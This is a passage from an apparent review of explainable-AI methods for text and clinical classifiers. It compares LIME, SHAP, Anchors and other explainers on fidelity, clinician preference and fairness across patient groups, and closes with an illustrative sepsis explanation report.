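The best evidence for FRED is the area under the deletion curve, which doesn't depend on the number of highlighted words. On the film reviews it was 0.204 for FRED and 0.295 for LIME. With 100 reviews, that difference is about 2.5 standard errors if we treat the two sets of scores as independent. So FRED may well rank words better than LIME for RoBERTa on long reviews, but its sufficiency score exaggerates the advantage.

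#### One method at two sizes

The Vienna group raised fidelity to BioBERT by 0.192 by going from ten itemsets per class to fifty, without changing the method. That gain is larger than BioCIE's lead over LIME in any of the nine comparisons in the BioCIE paper. It concerns short descriptions of whole classes, while the nine comparisons concern single predictions, but it is still a reason not to compare one method's long explanations with another's short ones.

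The BioCIE paper instead fixed fidelity at 80% agreement and compared the sizes of the explanations. But an itemset can contain several concepts, so BioCIE's four itemsets may not be quicker to read than LIME's 5.5 words.

### Feature lists and rules tested by outsiders

Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, compared other researchers' methods. They used 50,000 IMDb film reviews, half positive and half negative, and trained classifiers on 80% of them. The one they explained was a linear support vector machine that received each review as a bag of words and had an accuracy of 86.3%.

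They then trained simple models to reproduce its labels, using the 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 most common words, and measured how often the labels agreed. One of these models, BRCG, learns a very short set of yes-or-no rules.

| Surrogate | Form | 10 words | 100 words | 1,000 words | 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Word weights | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Naive Bayes | Word weights | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
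| Decision tree | 20 rules | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| BRCG | 1 or 2 rules | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.62 | Too slow |
| Random rules | 100 rules | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Cesarini and colleagues conclude that feature-based explanations have higher fidelity than rule-based ones. Their figures support this for their classifier, but not for text classification in general. A linear support vector machine and logistic regression both add up word weights and apply a threshold, so the best surrogate had the same form as the original model. Near-perfect agreement between them is therefore unsurprising.

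Rules are an inefficient way to express such a sum. Suppose a model returns 1 if at least 6 of 11 words are present. A linear surrogate can describe it with 11 equal weights and a threshold, but doing so with rules of the form "all six of these words are present" takes 462 rules. Rules suit some other models better. If a model returns 1 when exactly one of two words is present, two short rules describe it perfectly, while a linear surrogate with a threshold cannot. Cesarini and colleagues explained only their linear model, although they had also trained a random forest and a gradient-boosted model, either of which would have been a fairer test.

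The models also differ in size. With 10,000 words, logistic regression can use 10,000 weights, while the decision tree has 20 rules averaging about eight conditions each. With only ten words, the decision tree slightly outperformed naive Bayes, so a rule set can beat a feature list even on this linear classifier.

#### LIME, SHAP and Anchors in the same study

Cesarini and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP by removing groups of words and checking whether the model's output changed in proportion to the words' total weight. LIME's correlation was between 0.91 and 0.94 with 100 or more words, which is encouraging for LIME on a linear model. SHAP reached 0.78 with 1,000 words and then exceeded the 64 GB memory limit. The ten-word results are unreliable because randomly generated weights had a correlation of −0.82, when we would expect a value near zero. The researchers didn't measure label agreement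 for LIME, SHAP or Anchors.

Anchors did little better than guessing on a different measure, the share of correct predictions when its rules were applied to reviews, which was between 0.54 and 0.65. An anchor's precision is measured only on altered versions of the review it explains, and the words that supported it there may be missing from other reviews.

LIME also scored a perfect 1.00 for stability, both between runs and after small changes such as typos and synonyms. Burger and colleagues found that LIME's top words changed a lot on other texts, but they searched for the rewordings that would change them most. Almost every method in the Cesarini study scored close to 1 for stability, so its test may be too lenient to detect changes in which words rank highest.

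#### What the users preferred

Cesarini and colleagues recruited 42 people online to classify reviews with and without explanations. Anchors reduced response times the most, which the researchers took as a sign of usefulness. But when 39 participants chose the explanation they trusted most, 27 picked the logistic regression's word list, 9 the decision tree, 2 LIME and 1 Anchors. Some explained that the words they saw were "really related to the movie".

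So the method that came first for speed came last for trust, and neither result is evidence of faithfulness.

### GPT-4o as an explainer

A language model could also serve as the explainer, choosing which words to mask, examining the classifier's responses and assigning the weights. Researchers at McMaster University tested this in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (2026), using GPT-4o to explain BioLinkBERT, a transformer that classified published medical studies by whether they were methodologically rigorous.

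They selected 200 studies, spread evenly across the range of BioLinkBERT's predicted probabilities, so the sample included many uncertain cases. For each study, GPT-4o

1. masked every token separately and received BioLinkBERT's new prediction each time;
2. chose 10 to 30 combinations of tokens to mask, saw the results, and repeated this ten times;
3. assigned an importance score to every token, in batches of 20.

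In one version, GPT-4o received only the positions of the tokens. In the other, it also received the tokens themselves and the criteria that human reviewers use to judge rigor.

The researchers then masked the tokens in order of importance and averaged the change in BioLinkBERT's predicted probability of rigor. They counted a fall as success for tokens that supposedly supported rigor, and a rise for those that supposedly opposed it.

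| Explainer | All tokens (95% interval) | Supporting tokens | Opposing tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.222 (0.200 to 0.244) | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 (0.202 to 0.247) | 0.326 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 (0.012 to 0.038) | 0.045 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, with the tokens | 0.029 (0.014 to 0.043) | 0.049 | −0.021 |

GPT-4o did far worse than either established method, SHAP or integrated gradients. Its scores had almost no correlation with theirs, whereas the two methods' scores had a moderate correlation of 0.37 with each other. Too few classifier queries can't be the reason, because for a text of 512 tokens, GPT-4o was given the results of more than 600 maskings, while SHAP used 86.

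The negative values mean that masking the tokens GPT-4o had listed as opposing rigor lowered BioLinkBERT's predicted probability that a study was rigorous. The researchers suspected that the signs were reversed, but reversing them made the overall scores worse. A simpler explanation is that masking almost any large group of tokens lowers the probability because it brings the text closer to a blank input, to which BioLinkBERT gave a probability of only 11.7%. If so, a random list would also score above zero for supporting tokens and below zero for opposing ones, as GPT-4o's lists did. The researchers did not include a random ranking to check this.

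It also lacks a useful baseline that ranks tokens by the effect of masking each one on its own. GPT-4o already had those effects after step 1, and a few lines of code could have produced the ranking. If that ranking scored close to SHAP, we would know that GPT-4o had the necessary information and failed to use it.

The researchers tried only two prompts and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so their conclusion about current language models in general is too broad. Newer models may handle long tables of numbers much better.

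GPT-4o returned scores rather than prose, so the experiment doesn't measure what a fluent explanation adds or omits. Other researchers have used language models to turn SHAP values into plain text, which could introduce further errors. Suppose "randomized" has a weight of +0.20, "pilot" −0.15 and "2019" +0.08. A language model might write that the classifier judged the study rigorous because random allocation reduces bias. This adds a reason that isn't in the weights, since the classifier may respond to the word without representing anything about bias. It also omits "pilot", which counted against the prediction, and "2019", which looks irrelevant. Publication years appeared among the important tokens for SHAP and integrated gradients, so omitting them could hide a weakness in the classifier. Showing the original weights beside the prose would let a reader notice such changes.

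### Agreement between LIME and SHAP

Some researchers treat agreement between two explainers as a reason to trust both. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, Alalawi (2026) used blood tests, age and sex from 615 people to train five models to distinguish blood donors from patients with hepatitis, fibrosis or cirrhosis. To compare LIME and SHAP, Alalawi counted how many features appeared in the top five of both.

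The overlap ranged from one to four features and averaged 4.0 for the random forest and 2.5 for logistic regression. Two random lists of five drawn from the 12 features would share 2.1 on average, so the result for logistic regression is barely better than chance.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of explanation. Alalawi's SHAP list averages each feature's importance over 50 people and all four classes, while each LIME list describes one person and one class. The lists could differ even if both were right. They could also share features but give them opposite signs, because the count ignores signs. For the cirrhosis case, LIME gave the liver enzyme GGT a positive weight in three models and a negative one in the other two.

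Even if two methods agreed perfectly, their explanations might not be faithful to the model, because both can lose the same interaction. Least squares and Shapley values both lost the interaction between "no" and "infection" in the toy note "no infection".

Alalawi also argues that a clinically trustworthy explanation should hold across different models. This standard, like averaging weights over many models, suits someone looking for markers of liver disease, but not someone asking why a particular model made a prediction. The models in this study seem to differ, since SHAP's rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 between the three tree-based models, but only at 0.52 to 0.57 between those models and the support vector machine.

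Alalawi could have tested faithfulness more directly for the logistic regression, whose coefficients show how each feature affects the class scores. Where LIME and SHAP disagreed about that model, he could have compared both lists with the coefficients.

### What a fair comparison would require

A fair comparison would run every method on the same trained models, using the same held-out texts and the same units. The models should include one that is nearly linear and one with strong interactions, because the Cesarini results show that the choice of original model can easily favour one form of explanation. If a method needs particular units, as BioCIE needs medical concepts, the other methods should use them too.

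The research groups should measure performance at several fixed explanation sizes, where size is the number of words or conditions a person has to read, not the number of rules. Plotting performance from one condition to fifty would show whether UNRAVEL still beats Anchors when both use ten conditions.

No single score can cover every form of explanation. If a surrogate makes predictions, researchers can measure its score and decision fidelity. They can test a set of highlighted words by removing them. Some explanations allow only one of these tests. For example, one UNRAVEL rule for the synthetic notes applies when five terms, including "meningitis" and "endocarditis", are all absent. Researchers can't remove absent terms, but they can add one and see whether the network's prediction changes.

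Removal tests should remove words in more than one way, so that they don't favour an explainer that uses the same placeholder as the test. Besides the trivial baselines, every table should include a ranking based on deleting one word at a time, because there is little reason to use a more elaborate method that can't beat it.

Most of the published tests are also too small to detect modest differences. FRED's average comprehensiveness score on film reviews was 0.03 higher than LIME's, but the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.42 between reviews. If the two sets of scores were independent, a study would need about 3,000 reviews per method for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Comparing the two methods' scores on each review would probably reduce that number, but 20 discharge summaries would still be far too few.

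Ideally, people with no stake in any of the methods would run the tests, and each method's developers would check its settings beforehand. Cesarini and colleagues published their code, so other researchers could start by rerunning their comparison on a nonlinear model.

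## Choosing and reporting an explanation for patient care

A doctor may want an explanation to check one prediction, to find a fault in the model or to decide on treatment. An omission that is harmless for one purpose can be serious for another.

### Start from the user's question

To check a prediction, a doctor compares the model's evidence with what they know about the patient. The most damaging omissions are evidence against the prediction, negations, and whether someone measured a value or software filled it in. A short list of weighted features suits this task if it includes negative weights and highlights the words in the note itself, so that the doctor sees the "no" in front of "infection". If the doctor suspects an error in the record, a rule that doesn't include the suspect entry offers some reassurance, but correcting the entry and rerunning the model is a better check.

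One case is rarely enough to find a systematic fault. Elshawi, Al-Mallah and Sakr (2019), in *On the interpretability of machine learning-based model for predicting hypertension*, applied five dataset-wide methods and two local ones to a random forest trained on data from 23,095 patients who had taken a treadmill test. They conclude that the dataset-wide methods have the advantage of covering the whole population. A developer looking for faults should probably start with rules or word lists pooled over many patients, then change the suspicious words and check whether the model's output changes. The main risk is that pooling hides a rare pattern.

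Treatment decisions need information that no explanation of the model contains. In *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models*, Chari, Acharya and colleagues (2023) collected questions that clinicians might ask about a risk score, including which treatment to suggest for a patient at increased risk of heart disease and what a patient's HbA1c was at the time of the prediction. Their model predicted kidney disease in people with newly diagnosed diabetes from diagnosis codes, age group and sex, so even a perfect explanation of it could not have included HbA1c. They instead took answers from the patient's record and diabetes guidelines, and a panel of four medical experts found this useful.

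A large weight also isn't evidence that changing the measurement would help the patient. Asthma, for example, was linked to fewer pneumonia deaths because patients with asthma received intensive care.

| Purpose | Omissions that matter most | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|
| Check one prediction | Opposing evidence, negations, filled-in values | Short weighted list, highlighted in the note |
| Find a fault in the model | Rare patterns, correlated substitutes | Rules or lists pooled over many patients, then deletion tests |
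| Decide on treatment | Effects of treatment, the patient's other conditions | Guideline passages and trial evidence, with similar patients as background |

Free text can make any of these easier to read, but its content has to come from somewhere the hospital can check.

### What 32 clinicians preferred

In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) asked 32 clinicians to compare four forms of explanation. The original model was UmlsBERT, a transformer that predicted in-hospital death from intensive-care admission notes in MIMIC-III. Its macro F1 was 66.4%. About 10% of the test patients died, so always predicting survival would have scored about 47%.

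Each participant saw one example of each form, rated how understandable, reasonable and useful it was, and then ranked all four.

| Form | What the participant saw | Ranked first by | Common complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rationale | GPT-4's main reasons for and against the predicted outcome | 15 | Jargon, no confidence levels or cited protocols |
| LIME | Highlighted words, in one colour for each outcome | 12 | Irrelevant words, the same word highlighted repeatedly |
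| Similar patients | Three earlier patients, with matching terms highlighted | 5 (by subtraction) | Weak matches, unimportant drugs highlighted |
| Attention | The 30% of words with the highest attention weights | 0 | Words such as "of" and "with" |

No participant gave the written rationales a negative rating for understandability or reasonableness, and 18 agreed that the rationales increased confidence, compared with 12 for LIME. Of those who preferred the rationales, 67% expected considerable or significant time savings, compared with 75% of those who preferred LIME. One participant wanted highlights when time was short and rationales when there was more time.

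Explanations based on similar patients did better on trust than LIME or attention, but clinicians liked them least for use in real settings. The paper reports their average rank there as 4 out of 4, which can be a true average only if every clinician ranked them last.

Hou and Wang recruited their participants through Upwork, a freelancing site. Twenty-five of the participants were nurses and three were doctors. Their preferences may not carry over to hospital physicians.

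#### Preference and faithfulness

The study didn't measure faithfulness. Fifteen participants described the rationales as accurate, but Hou and Wang put such comments in a category for explanations that match a clinician's expectations and way of thinking, so the comments are about plausibility.

GPT-4's rationales were the most popular form of explanation but had the weakest connection to UmlsBERT, the model they were supposed to explain, because GPT-4 wrote them from the note and the predicted outcome, without access to UmlsBERT's calculations. If UmlsBERT had predicted death because of a phrase in the note's template, GPT-4 could still have written a convincing paragraph about cardiac arrest.

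The software retrieved similar patients only if their outcome matched the prediction. If seven of the ten closest patients had survived, a clinician reading a prediction of death would still have seen three who died. Showing the closest patients regardless of outcome would fix this and give the clinician a reason to doubt some predictions.

Attention came last partly because it highlighted the words "of" and "with", but those highlights could still be faithful to the model. Hou and Wang also screened out examples with obviously wrong or irrelevant content, which made the comparison of formats fairer but meant that participants never had to deal with a bad explanation.

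I think the results are good evidence that these clinicians like sentences and dislike scattered highlights. A hospital could therefore turn tested weights into sentences and keep the numbers beside them.

### The case against explaining single predictions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour but reject relying on them for individual patients. Clinicians often can't tell whether the explanation of one case is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. If a heatmap covers the kidney, for example, a clinician may assume the model recognised a kidney, when it could have responded to something else in the same place. Ghassemi and colleagues caution against requiring explanations for clinical models.

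Babic and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They argue that the black box still makes the decision and that a simplified account gives the reader a false impression of understanding it, which they call "ersatz understanding" (quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*).

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply that the objection applies mostly to images. Unlike a pixel, glucose and body-mass index have meaning by themselves, so a clinician who sees them listed can judge whether the prediction is sensible.

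This reply is only partly convincing, because a clear name identifies the measurement but not how the model used it. For example, "infection" is a clear word, but its weight of +0.5 in the note "no infection" is still misleading. Named measurements do have a practical advantage, because a clinician can change the glucose value and rerun the model. Nobody can make the equivalent change to whatever the model detected in the region of a kidney.

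Cinà and colleagues answer several other criticisms:

- Explanations can be wrong, but every technology has failure modes, and hospitals should use a simple model where possible.
- Users misread explanations, but researchers also misuse p-values, and the remedy for both is training.
- Clinical trials are the proper test of a medical tool, but a hospital can have both, and an explanation may expose an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial.
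- Clinicians need some grasp of the model's reasons to keep control over it.

The third reply seems the strongest to me because it uses explanations to study the model, a use Ghassemi and colleagues accept. The fourth depends on clinicians having time to exercise control. Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in The Lancet in June 2026 that human oversight of medical AI often becomes cursory approval under time pressure, according to a summary in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop* (2026).

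#### Explanations of a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians avoid being misled by a bad model. They randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see a model's predictions with or without explanations. Participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be causes of patients' acute respiratory failure. Each participant was to see two cases without a model, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one.

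Without the model, accuracy was 73.0%.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Explanations recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The data are therefore compatible with no benefit or a moderate benefit, but not a full recovery.

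The explanations in this trial were heatmaps on chest X-rays, not word lists. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and whose heatmap pointed to areas of low bone density. Co-author Michael Sjoding told Axios that another model was biased to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients, and that its heatmap highlighted body fat (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023). The heatmaps did point to irrelevant evidence, but a clinician had to infer from a coloured patch of bone that the model was using age, whereas a list would have printed "age 84". A list might therefore work better, but this trial did not test that.

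Other studies give mixed support for explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Seeing a model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain wasn't significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all the advice in that study was correct. An explanation that only made people more willing to accept the advice would have raised accuracy there, but it would lower accuracy when the model was wrong.

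### Worse explanations for some groups

Rudin objects that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, but this does not establish which patients its errors affect. Suppose a surrogate matches the original model's decisions for 95% of 900 patients in one group and 60% of 100 patients in another. Overall agreement is 91.5%, which looks good, although explanations for the smaller group are poor.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured such gaps on four tabular datasets. Ghassemi was also one of the researchers. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each dataset and explained them with LIME, SHAP and two dataset-wide surrogates, a small decision tree and a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each measurement. They used two measures:

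- the shortfall, which is average fidelity minus the fidelity for the worst-served group;
- the mean gap, which is the difference in fidelity between two groups, averaged over all pairs of groups.

The table shows LIME's decision fidelity to the neural networks, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Shortfall | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students | Passes the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 | 12.2 |
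| Census | Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Defendants | Reoffends | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| MIMIC patients | Dies in intensive care | Two sexes | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The alarming 21-point figure comes from data on law students, while LIME's gaps on the clinical data were small. In the census data, a shortfall of 6.9 and a gap of 20.6 imply that the worse-served sex made up about two thirds of the people, so checking only minority groups would have missed the problem.

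The clinical gaps were larger when measured by AUC. When a decision tree imitated the logistic regression for intensive-care deaths, its decision fidelity differed by only 1.2 points between the sexes, but its AUC differed by 8.1. The regression's own AUC against the true outcomes differed by 3.6. Because deaths are rare, a tree can rank one sex's risks much less faithfully than the other's with little effect on decisions at a threshold of 0.5.

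SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, which follows from local accuracy. With fewer features, gaps appeared in SHAP and widened in LIME. The short lists that clinicians can read may therefore be less equal than the full lists that researchers test.

#### Why the gaps matter

Unequal errors can also mislead an auditor who uses the surrogate to judge whether the original model is fair. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

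(surrogate's gap between groups) − (model's gap between groups) = (mean error in group 1) − (mean error in group 0),

where each gap is group 1's average prediction minus group 0's, and an error is the surrogate's output minus the model's. Suppose the model gives women and men the same average risk, 0.20. If the surrogate is 0.03 too high for women on average and 0.02 too low for men, it will show a gap of 0.05 that the model doesn't have. Errors in the other direction could hide a real gap.

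The researchers also simulated an admissions officer who relied on a model and its explanations. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in accuracy between decisions about men and decisions about women. The officer's simulated behaviour came from earlier user studies of a different task, so the result suggests what could happen but doesn't measure actual harm.

Two remedies had limited success. Refitting the LIME surrogate with extra weight on the samples it had got wrong reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but some gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. For the decision tree, balancing the groups in the training data made little difference in most cases and increased the gap for the logistic regression on the clinical data.

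#### Later evidence

*A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* (2023) later supported the general concern, though it did not repeat the experiment. It examined a model that rates surgeons' skill from video and compared the reliability of its explanations for surgeons operating on prostates of different sizes. On a scale where higher is better, the explanations scored 0.54 for one group and 0.47 for the other at the first hospital, 0.63 for both at the second, and 0.58 and 0.63 at the third, where the second group had the higher score. If this also happens with clinical text, a hospital can't rely on a vendor's scores for each group and has to measure its own.

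Explanations with equal fidelity across groups may still be unfair. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that equal attributions across groups are necessary but not sufficient for "epistemic fairness", meaning that all groups are equally able to understand explanations and act on them.

### A worked report for one prediction

The report below is for a 67-year-old man whom a text-based model has flagged for sepsis. The model, patient and numbers are illustrative.

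| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Check whether the warning fits this patient |
| Prediction | Risk 0.72 (the model warns above 0.50) |
| Units | 48 words and phrases, with each negation joined to its finding |
| Neighbourhood | 5,000 versions of the note, masking each unit with probability ¼, plus 1,000 fresh versions for testing |
| Size | Five of 48 units |
| Weights | "hypotension" +0.26, "lactate 3.4" +0.18, "blood cultures sent" +0.07, "rigors" +0.05, "afebrile" −0.04, intercept 0.19 |
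| Surrogate's score for this note | 0.71 |
| Score fidelity | R² 0.82, average error 0.05 (0.13 for a constant) |
| Decision fidelity | 92% agreement, macro F1 0.91 (62% and 0.38 for always warning) |
| Group-level fidelity | 94% agreement for patients under 80, 79% for those aged 80 or over |
| Repeat runs | In 20 runs, the top two units never changed and the fifth changed in seven |
| Strongest omitted interaction | "hypotension" with "lactate 3.4", +0.16 |

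The interaction comes from four queries. The model predicts a risk of 0.72 for the intact note, 0.42 without "hypotension", 0.50 without "lactate 3.4", and 0.36 without either. Removing each finding alone lowers the risk by 0.30 and 0.22, which add up to 0.52, but removing both lowers it by only 0.36. The difference of 0.16 is the part of the predicted risk that requires both findings.

This matters if the lactate result turns out to belong to another patient. Subtracting its weight from the surrogate's score leaves 0.53, which would still trigger a warning, but the model returns 0.50, which does not. Checking all 1,128 pairs takes 1,177 queries, fewer than fitting the surrogate did.

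The group figures come from 2,000 other patients, 260 of them aged 80 or over. For each patient, the software builds a surrogate in the same way and compares its decision with the model's on a fresh altered note. With 260 patients, the 79% figure has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The hospital needs to calculate the group figures only once for each version of the model and explainer, but it has to run the other checks for each patient.

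The hospital should decide in advance when to withhold an explanation. In this example, the software shows none if any of the following is true:

- the surrogate and the model make different decisions about the patient's own note;
- R² is below 0.70 on the fresh versions;
- decision agreement is below 85% for a group the patient belongs to;
- the top unit changes in more than two of the 20 runs;
- an omitted interaction reverses the direction of a displayed weight.

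The 67-year-old's explanation passes. An 84-year-old whose own note had the same figures would get no explanation, because agreement for his age group is only 79%. The screen should then show the prediction and state that no reliable explanation is available, rather than show a rationale written by another model.

The hospital should also count how often it withholds explanations from each group. A strict rule for withholding explanations protects older patients from misleading ones, but it also leaves their doctors with less to check. The hospital therefore still needs an explainer that works for older patients.
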